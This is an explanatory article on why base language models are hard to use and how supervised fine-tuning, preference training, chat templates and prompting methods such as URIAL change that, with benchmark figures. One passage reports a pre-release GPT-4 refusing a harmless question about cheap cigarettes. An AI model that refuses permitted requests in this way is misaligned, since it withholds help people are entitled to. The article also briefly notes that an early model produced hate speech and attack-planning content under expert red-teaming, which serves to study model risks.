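# Why a capable base model can be hard to use without fine-tuning, and what preference training changes about usability

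## What is a base model, and what is added to make it an assistant?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This phase, *pretraining*, produces a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict the next token. In a second phase, *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests.

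Most of what an assistant knows is already in the base model, even though base models are awkward to use. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, both as a base model and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model. Some individual scores changed much more. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of only four answers on a 30-question paper, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%.

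The base model took those exams with prompts unlike what people normally type into a chat window. OpenAI's sample prompt, for AP Art History, begins with the heading "ANSWER KEY" and gives five problems, each with a written explanation and the correct letter, before the question the model has to answer. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the base and fine-tuned models on the free-response questions, because its way of collecting essays probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

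OpenAI's research page *GPT-4* says that the base model "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer", meaning that users have to word the input carefully to get the output they want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same point on Lex Fridman's podcast. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he says that a base model has knowledge in it and can pass tests, but "it's not very useful or at least it's not easy to use". He thinks human feedback fixes this with "remarkably little data". When Fridman wondered why a little guidance made the model seem so much better, Altman answered that it might just be because the model is easier to use, so people get what they want more often on the first try, even if the capability was there before.

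Altman made these remarks in a conversation, as head of the company selling the product, and put no number on "little". He also conceded that the science of this part was at a much earlier stage than the science of pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its account of the model's risks, gives some firmer support for the first half of the claim. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, and it left the base model out of the published comparison because even these experts had found it hard to use effectively.

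Developers still describe this gap in models newer than GPT-4. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes the Indian-language model Evon, reports that pretraining made the base model fluent in its target languages but that fluency alone did not make it a helpful assistant.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, uses the example "The study found that". A model might give "participants" 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special end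 token or the text reaches a length limit.

Choosing a token is a separate step from predicting the probabilities, and it has its own settings. Always choosing the most likely token would give "participants" every time, and over a long passage it tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. Most systems instead adjust the probabilities using a number called the temperature, then draw a token at random in proportion to the adjusted probabilities. To adjust them, the system raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is initially 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 it is about 7 times as likely, and at a temperature of 2 it is only 1.6 times as likely.

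Pretraining sets the probabilities. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this sum as large as possible over the whole corpus:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$ in a document, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the next word in the document is "students", to which the model gave a probability of 3%. The position then contributes $\log 0.03$, or about −3.5, and training adjusts the weights to make "students" a little more likely after such an opening. If the word had been "participants", the contribution would have been about −2.5 and the adjustment smaller.

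The formula rewards only giving a high probability to whatever the writer of the document put next. It has no term for truth or for answering a person's question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that the root of the problem is that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document, and documents that begin with a question continue in many ways. OpenAI describes GPT-4's pretraining data as including correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and statements that contradict each other.

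Better data would help less than one might expect, because even good textbooks print wrong answers to explain what is wrong with them, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position*. In one open pretraining corpus, they found a passage demonstrating a common mistake in applying supply and demand. For a model trained on such text, a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the error can be a plausible continuation of an exam question. They conclude that when a base model reasons correctly, this is "purely incidental" to its objective. That seems right about the objective, but correct answers can still be common. When the preceding text makes correct answers the obvious pattern, as OpenAI's answer key did, the likely continuation is usually the correct answer, and the base model scores 73.7%.

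### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with demonstrations. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers collect example prompts, pair each with a good response, and go on training the model to predict the next token. The sum now runs over the response $y$ alone, given the prompt $x$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mathematics has hardly changed, but the training text now always shows someone getting what they asked for. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Barolo notes that modern systems often train on millions of examples, many of them synthetic.

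*Preference training* comes next. Raters judge which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, so they no longer have to write good answers themselves. Training then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Some methods do this directly, while RLHF uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' choices and scores new responses accordingly.

The third stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, replaces the judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, drew its training prompts from 14 checkable environments, including code generation, tool use and instruction following. The researchers kept only prompts that the models they were training sometimes solved and sometimes failed, since a model learns nothing from a prompt it always or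 never solves. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt in a training step. An attempt with a formatting fault, such as a stray end marker, earned no reward, so even this stage trains formatting as well as correctness.

In the demonstration stage (SFT), the model learns to reproduce responses that somebody else supplied, while in reinforcement learning it generates its own responses and the reward determines which of them become more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a common view that SFT draws out and formats abilities from pretraining more than it teaches new ones, an empirical claim that researchers dispute.

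Not every developer follows this order. Some add a "mid-training" stage before post-training, which uses a smaller and better selection of text on subjects such as mathematics and code. Chan and colleagues note that others have applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers, without first training it on demonstrations.

### The chat template

An assistant has to distinguish the user's words from its own. Because the model receives a single sequence of tokens, developers mark the turns with a *chat template*, a fixed layout that uses special tokens as labels. In OpenAI's ChatML layout, reproduced in PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documentation, each turn starts with a start marker and the name of a role and finishes with an end marker. The three roles are "system" for standing instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant"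 for the model's. The chat software wraps the person's message in the user's markers, which the person doesn't see, and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues from there.

After SFT, the model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as it did before. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. SFT adds a reliable link between the assistant's marker and successful responses. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks for university-level statistics explained as if to a child, and the response begins by asking the "little buddy" to imagine a bag of coloured candies. The training counts only the model's predictions for the response, not those for the user's words. In thousands of such examples, the text after the assistant's marker is a successful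 response to what came before it, so a good answer becomes the likely continuation. The markers are strings that the model is not expected to have met in pretraining, so they carry no other associations.

The model also learns from the template where to stop. During pretraining, the end token marks the end of a document, which may come pages after the answer to any question in it. In SFT, the end token comes directly after the response.

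Developers treat the chat format as something the model has to learn. *EngGPT2* (2026) introduced its template at the SFT stage and used that stage to teach the model the roles and control tokens explicitly. For Evon, the "chat protocol" also included calling tools, keeping up a conversation, and replying in the language and script the user asked for. Hugging Face warns that a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. Putting a template around a question does little for a base model, to which the markers are unfamiliar strings, unless its pretraining data already included assistant-style text.

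### What "usable" means

A model is *usable*, as the term is used here, if it reliably gives relevant, complete and well-formed answers without special prompting. A model that answers properly on one try in five is not usable, even if that one answer is excellent, and neither is a model that needs to see five solved problems before every question.

A model's usability is different from its knowledge, which is the information its weights hold, and from its ability, which is what it can do with the best possible prompt. The GPT-4 base model had plenty of both but was still hard to use. InstructGPT followed instructions far more dependably than its base model, but Ouyang and colleagues report that it still made up facts. A person who asks such a model about something it does not know may get a quick, tidy, complete answer that is false. When a base model fails a question, the failure alone does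 not show whether it lacked the answer or continued the text in some other direction, and much of the research on base models is aimed at distinguishing the two.

A model can be usable without being safe. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and usability is closest to helpfulness, which they define as helping users solve their task. OpenAI tested both the release version of GPT-4 and an earlier one, GPT-4-early, which it had tuned to follow instructions but with minimal safety measures. Experts could work with GPT-4-early, but when they deliberately probed it, it produced hate speech and content useful for planning attacks.

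Altman told Fridman that RLHF may not even be mostly a technique for alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), since it also makes the system more usable, and that the division between alignment and capability is fuzzier than people think. The same training often improves both alignment and usability, but it can also put them in conflict. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, one pre-release version of GPT-4 replied that its programming did not allow it to give out information on obtaining harmful products. A later version warned about smoking and then listed tobacco shops and duty-free stores. The question was harmless and the model already had the answer, so safety training had made the earlier version less useful to the person asking.

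## Why does a base model often fail to give an answer it knows?

A base model can match an answer to its question and still not produce it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this with Meta's open model Llama-2-7B in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They tested whether the model gave the right response to a request a higher probability than a good response to some other request. The base model did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than a version they had fine-tuned on 1,030 demonstrations (77.4%). Neither figure is close to 100%, probably in part because a response's total probability shrinks with every token, so a short response to the wrong request can be more probable than a long response to the right one.

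When both models had to write their own responses, an AI judge preferred the base model's only 2.4% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model may assign a higher probability to the right response than to the wrong one, but that some text that isn't a response at all may be more probable than either. For example, the most likely text after a request for a tiramisu recipe might be a request for a cake recipe.

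*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) lists four ways base models respond to a question. The model may repeat the question, add further questions, or give more background to it, all of which leave the person without an answer. It may also answer in a way people don't like, for instance incoherently or with little useful information.

### A question is weak evidence that an answer comes next

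To a model that predicts documents, a question is evidence about what kind of document it is in. Questions appear on help pages, where answers usually follow, but also on exam papers and in lists of essay topics, where the next thing is usually another question. If $d$ stands for a kind of document, the chance of an answer is an average over the possible kinds:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid d, \text{prompt})$$

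Suppose a question is equally likely to come from an exam paper, where an answer follows 2% of the time, or from a help page, where one follows 90% of the time. An accurate predictor will produce an answer 46% of the time, however much it knows about the subject. A model that predicts its training text well will match this rate even if it never calculates it explicitly.

Ouyang and colleagues print several outputs of this kind from GPT-3, the base model they used to make InstructGPT. They asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French, none of which mentioned the frog. One was about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is how a list of writing exercises would continue. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, started the story.

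In another example, they showed GPT-3 a short Python function that calculates binomial coefficients and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four options, labelled A to D, such as "to store the value of C[0]", but did not choose one. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but did not pick among the outputs. They also note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. The model can evidently treat the question as one to answer, but a person who asks only once may not get an answer.

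Newer base models do the same. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call these failures "completion traps". One of their prompts asks for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job, and ends by saying that she is not sure what to do. Llama-3.1-8B continued, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" Google's Gemma-3-12B added marking instructions, with partial credit for good ideas that might work. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote half a sentence about how to entice donors and stopped at a colon. Gemma's continuation is a good guess about the document, since the prompt reads like a homework assignment.

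Fine-tuned models make the opposite mistake. When Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence to complete, the models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted.

A few words can be enough to establish what kind of document a base model is continuing. Lin and colleagues found that an untuned Llama-2 could fluently answer a question when its reply was started with "Thank you for asking! The". Text that starts this way nearly always continues with an answer.

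Base models vary a great deal in how often they answer a bare question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths problems to several open base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output attempted an answer, correct or not, or continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by far the largest model tested at 685 billion parameters, had the lowest answering rate when given only the question. Both it and Llama-3.1-8B answered more often when the researchers presented the problem as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without that framing.

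The likely reason is that Qwen's developers put question-and-answer text into the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included data from chat models, and they suspect that the model learned from questions and answers joined into single texts. Hewitt and colleagues say such data is becoming common in pretraining, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included any. Its base version won only 4.7% of comparisons with its fine-tuned version. A recent base model that answers readily may therefore have had some of its assistant training during pretraining.

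### The likely author may be wrong

When a document continues with an answer, a base model predicts the answer that document would probably contain, which may not be the best one the model could give. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. To predict the next post in a forum thread, the model has to predict what the person posting would write, including their mistakes.

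Some of these mistakes are popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a benchmark of questions designed to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because people often write them. GPT-3 gave many such answers. A larger model should give more of them if nothing else changes, because it imitates its training text more closely.

GPT-3 could also give silly answers to silly questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it wrote that eating socks gives a taste of "the essence of enlightenment". A page that opens with that question is probably a joke, so the answer is a reasonable prediction and weak evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about socks. InstructGPT did not do much better, since it took the question seriously and offered several theories of why people eat socks.

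This failure is easier to measure in computer code, because tests can check whether a program works. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) discusses an earlier experiment with Codex, a language model trained further on Python code. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts grew with size. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code.

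Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, altered operators in partly written programs and asked models to finish them. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by more than half. Imitation can't explain all of that drop, because a program is harder to finish correctly when the existing code contains a potential bug. The Codex result is better evidence of imitation, since a larger model ought to be better at working around a bug.

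Post-training does not necessarily remove the problem. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, correctly completed 45.42% of ordinary snippets but only 22.89% of snippets from code prone to bugs. In the bug-prone code, 32.6% of its completions were buggy.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a test that changed only the apparent source of a question. The researchers trained a model on web pages with each page's address at the top, then put different addresses above the questions in a common-sense test. The model scored 7.3% higher with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, than with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Suitable addresses made little difference to a model with standard pretraining. An ordinary base model has to infer a text's source from other clues, such as spelling, tone and layout.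 A hurried, badly typed question may look like the kind of text that precedes a poor answer.

### Nothing marks the end of the reply

A person who asks a question wants the text to stop after the answer. A base model learned the end token from whole documents, so it gives that token a low probability when the document seems likely to continue. In its response to the sock question, for example, GPT-3 followed its remark about enlightenment with a new question about the true flavour of the awakened mind, then answered that as well.

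Hewitt and colleagues measured how much stopping matters by leaving the base model's weights alone and adjusting its probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule raises the score of the end token steadily as the response gets longer. Another penalises every token that the response has already used. The last changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example pushing down "I" and "We", with which the base model often began mistaken refusals. If $p_{\text{rules}}$ is the distribution that these scores define, the combined probability of a token $w$ after the text $x$ is

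$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding 4 to a token's score multiplies its probability, relative to a token the rules don't touch, by $e^4$, or about 55.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B's win rate against the fine-tuned version rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing the stopping rule lowered it the most, to 10.4%, compared with 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the 15 adjustments. The rules contain no information about the question, so the additional wins must come from answers the base model could already write. But the win rate is still below the 50% expected between equal models, and the researchers concede that only one of the three sample outputs they print is a good answer.

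A base model can also stop too early or run on too long. Cheng and colleagues found that coding prompts ending with the marks that close a code block often got an empty reply, probably because those marks looked like the end of a document. The researchers had to delete the marks before they could test the models. On a given task, up to 4.3% of the base models' outputs reached the 4,000-token limit without finishing, while the fine-tuned models almost never reached it. The base models' replies to the same prompt also varied more in length than the fine-tuned models' replies.

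### Sampling errors compound

An unlucky draw affects everything after it, because the model continues from whatever text is already there. Suppose each token has a chance $\varepsilon$ of derailing the reply, by starting a new question, say, or switching to another topic. The chance that a reply of $n$ tokens stays clean is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A model can be right about almost every token and still rarely finish a good answer, because a single bad token can derail the reply. If each token has a 1% chance of doing so, a reply of 300 tokens, roughly a few paragraphs, stays on track only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. If the chance is 0.1%, the reply stays on track about 74% of the time.

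This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but neither is quite true. The experiments with buggy code suggest that one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, while Liu and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3-Base correcting course partway through a maths problem, writing "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The 5% illustrates how quickly small risks add up over a long reply, and nobody has measured it for a particular model.

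Base models leave more room for unlucky sampling than fine-tuned models. Cheng and colleagues estimated the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. On maths problems, fine-tuning reduced it from about 9.3 to 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3 to 1.15 for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-8B was already at 1.24 as a base model, possibly because its pretraining data, like that of Qwen2.5, contained many worked answers. A high branching factor doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since there are many good ways to begin a sentence, but each additional option is another chance for the text to become unhelpful.

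Decoding settings can remove much of this risk without any training. Suppose that at each step one good token has a probability of 99% and one bad token has 1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the bad token's share falls to about 0.01%, and the chance of a 300-token reply with no bad tokens rises from 5% to 97%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so it never picks the bad one. The resulting prose is repetitive, so developers often add a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

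*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how much decoding settings matter on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10. With a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.5 on the first turn without any examples in its prompt. URIAL, an elaborate prompt that includes three example answers, raised the score only to about 7.0.

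The researchers then varied the temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. The unprompted base model was sensitive to both settings, especially temperature. With URIAL, nearly every combination gave similar results, except for a temperature of 1 with no top-p restriction, which lets the software draw very unlikely tokens. The fine-tuned version of Mistral scored about the same at all settings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even a fairly random draw produces good text.

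A score of 6.5 makes the unprompted base model look more usable than it is. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to 805 single-turn requests with those of a reference model, the same base model won only 2.9% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues also chose the most likely token at every step, and the base Llama-2-7B won just 2.4% of the time. Careful decoding protects a good answer once the model has started one, but it can't help when the most likely continuation is another question.

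### Why benchmark scores hide the problem

Developers usually test base models with few-shot prompts, which put several solved examples before the real question. These examples give the model help that it doesn't get when a person types only a question. OpenAI's answer-key prompt for GPT-4 is typical, and it removes nearly every obstacle. The solved problems make it clear that an answer comes next and how long it should be, and because the solutions are all correct, they suggest a competent author. Many multiple-choice tests also require only a one-letter answer, so even if 1% of tokens went wrong, 99% of the replies would be fine.

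The prompt can change a score enormously. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same problems in four formats, always picking the likeliest token:

| Prompt format | MATH500 (%) | Average of five maths benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples, then the question | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| The user-and-assistant conversation used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 50.6 | 26.5 |
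| The question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Every row used the same weights, so the zeros can't reflect a lack of mathematical ability. The usual few-shot test understated how well this model could answer a plain question, probably because its pretraining included question-and-answer text. For a base model trained without such text, the same kind of test is likely to make the model seem easier to use than it is.

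Scoring a model on the best of several attempts also hides unreliability. Liu and colleagues tested whether base models were ready for reinforcement learning using pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct. The measure suits that purpose because reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to reward. But a model with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 83% on pass@8, since $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$, while a person who asked each question once would get a wrong answer, or none, four times out of five.

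## How far can prompting alone turn a base model into an assistant?

A base model continues documents, so whoever writes the beginning has some control over the rest. *In-context learning* makes use of this: instructions or examples in the prompt produce a behaviour while the model's weights stay the same. The prompt works by changing which kinds of document are likely. By Bayes' rule, adding some text $e$ to a prompt changes the odds between two kinds of document, $d_1$ and $d_2$, like this:

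$$\frac{P(d_1 \mid \text{prompt}, e)}{P(d_2 \mid \text{prompt}, e)} = \frac{P(d_1 \mid \text{prompt})}{P(d_2 \mid \text{prompt})} \times \frac{P(e \mid d_1, \text{prompt})}{P(e \mid d_2, \text{prompt})}$$

The question in the earlier example was equally likely to come from a help page or an exam paper, so it got an answer 46% of the time. If the word "Answer:" is 20 times as likely to follow that question on a help page as on an exam paper, adding it raises the chance that the text is a help page from 50% to 95%, and the chance of an answer to 86%. Sample conversations raise the chance of an answer further because they make the document look like a transcript in which every question gets an answer.

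| What the model receives | What the document looks like | A likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "Why does bread go stale?" | An exam paper, a list of topics or a help page | "Why does it go stale faster in the fridge?" |
| The same question under the heading "Query", then the heading "Answer" | A page of questions and answers | One sentence about starch, then perhaps another query |
| Three complete conversations with an assistant, then the question under the same headings | A transcript of an assistant at work | A greeting, a numbered list of causes and an offer of more help |

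These continuations are invented, but real replies show a similar pattern. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave the base model Llama-2-7B questions on controversial topics. When the prompt added only the two headings, the replies averaged 37 words, and GPT-4 graded their helpfulness at 2.21 out of 5. When some rules and three sample conversations came before the question, the replies averaged about 200 words and scored 4.00. Meta's fine-tuned chat version of the model scored 4.78.

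### An early dialogue prompt

Before chat assistants were common, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried prompting base models to act as assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they put 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of each request. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, and in every one the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, presumably because such a character would avoid it.

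A prompt with one sample conversation did nearly as well as the version with all 14. Crowdworkers comparing replies from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, preferred the shorter prompt's replies 47% of the time. They weren't very sensitive judges, though, since they also preferred a model a quarter of the size 45% of the time. The researchers did not include a version with no prompt, because it would probably have broken the dialogue format and failed to stop.

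The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, was 8,192 tokens, and the long prompt left only about 1,500 of them for everything else. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would free the space used by the prompt, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. If that list is in the prompt, the model gives 64 a probability close to 1 as the next number. Fine-tuning on the list instead makes the model more likely to produce documents containing such lists, but not to start a new document with 64.

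Their solution, *context distillation*, trains the model to behave without the prompt as it originally did with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $X$ is other text, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the prompted model's, reaching zero when they match. The researchers ran the prompted model over a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions and answers. They stored its 50 most likely tokens at each position and trained on those probabilities. Crowdworkers slightly preferred the prompted original, choosing it about 53% of the time. Context distillation changes the weights, so the result is no longer a base model, but the only demonstrations anyone wrote for it were the 14 conversations.

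Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits. A model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant may imply that it can book a flight, because the assistants in its training text could.

### Three restyled examples

URIAL, the prompt that Lin and colleagues published in 2023, is only 1,011 tokens long. It starts with a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2's chat models, that introduces the rest as a list of conversations with a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. Three questions with answers follow. The questions are how to torture a friend who stole some money, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and what some common types of renewable energy are.

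The researchers rewrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. A plain example might answer the energy question with "Solar energy, wind energy" and a few more items. URIAL's answer opens with a greeting, explains each source in a numbered list and ends with an invitation to ask more questions. The answer about the friend is a refusal, but it also includes sympathy and a suggestion of what to do instead.

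Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded replies to 800 of them on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded replies to the other 200, which were malicious, on safety. The average scores out of 5 were:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, headings only | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | not reported |
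| Base model, examples retrieved for each question | 3.72 | not reported |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.74 |
| Meta's chat version | 4.47 | 4.67 |

About two-fifths of the larger model's gain came from safety, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. Without safety, the base model averages 3.70 with headings only and 4.69 with URIAL, which is still higher than the chat version's 4.60. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of replies and called 75.1% ties, preferring URIAL in 16.5% and the chat version in 8.4%.

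*In-Context Alignment* (2023) used retrieved examples to get a base Llama-2 to chat, filling up to 3,000 tokens of a 4,000-token window with them. Lin and colleagues later compared retrieved examples with three fixed ones. For each new question, their software retrieved the closest matches from a collection of 800,000 question-and-answer pairs. The three fixed examples, written in the right style, did better than the retrieved ones, which were relevant but varied in style.

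A longer version of URIAL with eight examples made Llama-2-7B safer but lowered its scores on everything else. Lin and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, maths and agents. They also say that URIAL can handle a conversation if the software adds the earlier turns to the prompt, and they give an example about a Bloody Mary. Llama-2-7B provides a usable recipe and keeps to the drink throughout, but three of its four replies start with "Hello!", as if the conversation had just begun. When the user asks for a name for their special version, it lists ten, seven of which contain "Bloody Mary".

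### The second turn

Zhao and colleagues put URIAL through a harder test. They compared nine base models using it with their official fine-tuned versions on both turns of MT-Bench. These are five of the nine pairs:

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Fine-tuned, first turn | Fine-tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
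| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the fine-tuned version on the first turn only with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their experiments. On the second turn, it scored lower with all nine models. Lin and colleagues' result therefore seems to depend partly on which models they compared. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score with URIAL rose by only 0.1, while the score of the fine-tuned version rose by 1.6.

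The careful decoding described earlier also accounts for part of URIAL's success. But even with URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won only 8.2% of comparisons with the reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The second turns are probably weak because every example conversation in URIAL ends after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended its three examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples, with a line introducing each group, raised it to 6.71. Adding six instead of three didn't help further. The fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

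### More examples soon stop helping

To find out whether a longer prompt could replace fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues added random examples from SkillMix, a high-quality set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. First-turn scores rose at first but levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell slightly after 100, although its context window has room for more than 200. By contrast, other researchers had found clear benefits from many examples in tasks such as translation and classification.

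The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the same examples. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did about equally well on the first turn whether it was prompted with them or fine-tuned on them. With 3 to 30 examples, Llama-3.1-8B did better when they were in the prompt, and it had to be fine-tuned on at least 2,000 to match its best prompted score. Both models did better on the second turn after fine-tuning, even though SkillMix contains only one-turn conversations. Adding more of these examples improved second turns when they were used for fine-tuning but made them worse when they were in the prompt.

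One explanation is that the examples mainly show the model what a reply looks like. Zhao and colleagues tested this by taking URIAL's examples apart, which gave these first-turn scores:

| What the examples contain | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
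| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The example answers alone gave nearly the whole benefit, as expected if the prompt works by establishing a kind of document. A list of assistant-like answers is likely to continue with another such answer, while a list of questions is likely to continue with another question. If the answers don't fit their questions, a good predictor should continue that pattern too. With six mismatched pairs instead of three, Llama's score fell to 2.13. Six correct pairs, including three found by search, scored 7.81, compared with 6.98 for the six answers alone, so the questions do contribute something when the examples are good enough.

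### How closely the replies can match

A high grade doesn't mean that a prompted base model writes what its fine-tuned version would have written. Lake and colleagues measured this directly, using the overlap between the sets of word stems, $A$ and $B$, in two replies:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two replies each contain 100 different word stems and share 50 of them, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. A chat model's wording varies from one reply to the next, so the fair target for a base model is the overlap between two replies from the same chat model. On open-ended requests for information and advice, that overlap was 0.34 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The base model wrote five replies to each request, and the one closest to the chat model's reply had an average overlap of 0.33 with it.

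The prompt that produced this striking match supplied much of the content, because it included a GPT-4 summary of the chat model's own reply to the same question. On the controversial questions, the closest of five replies scored 0.31 with the summary and 0.24 with ordinary URIAL, against a target of 0.36. A person who asks once would get something closer to the average reply, which scored only 0.25 with the summary.

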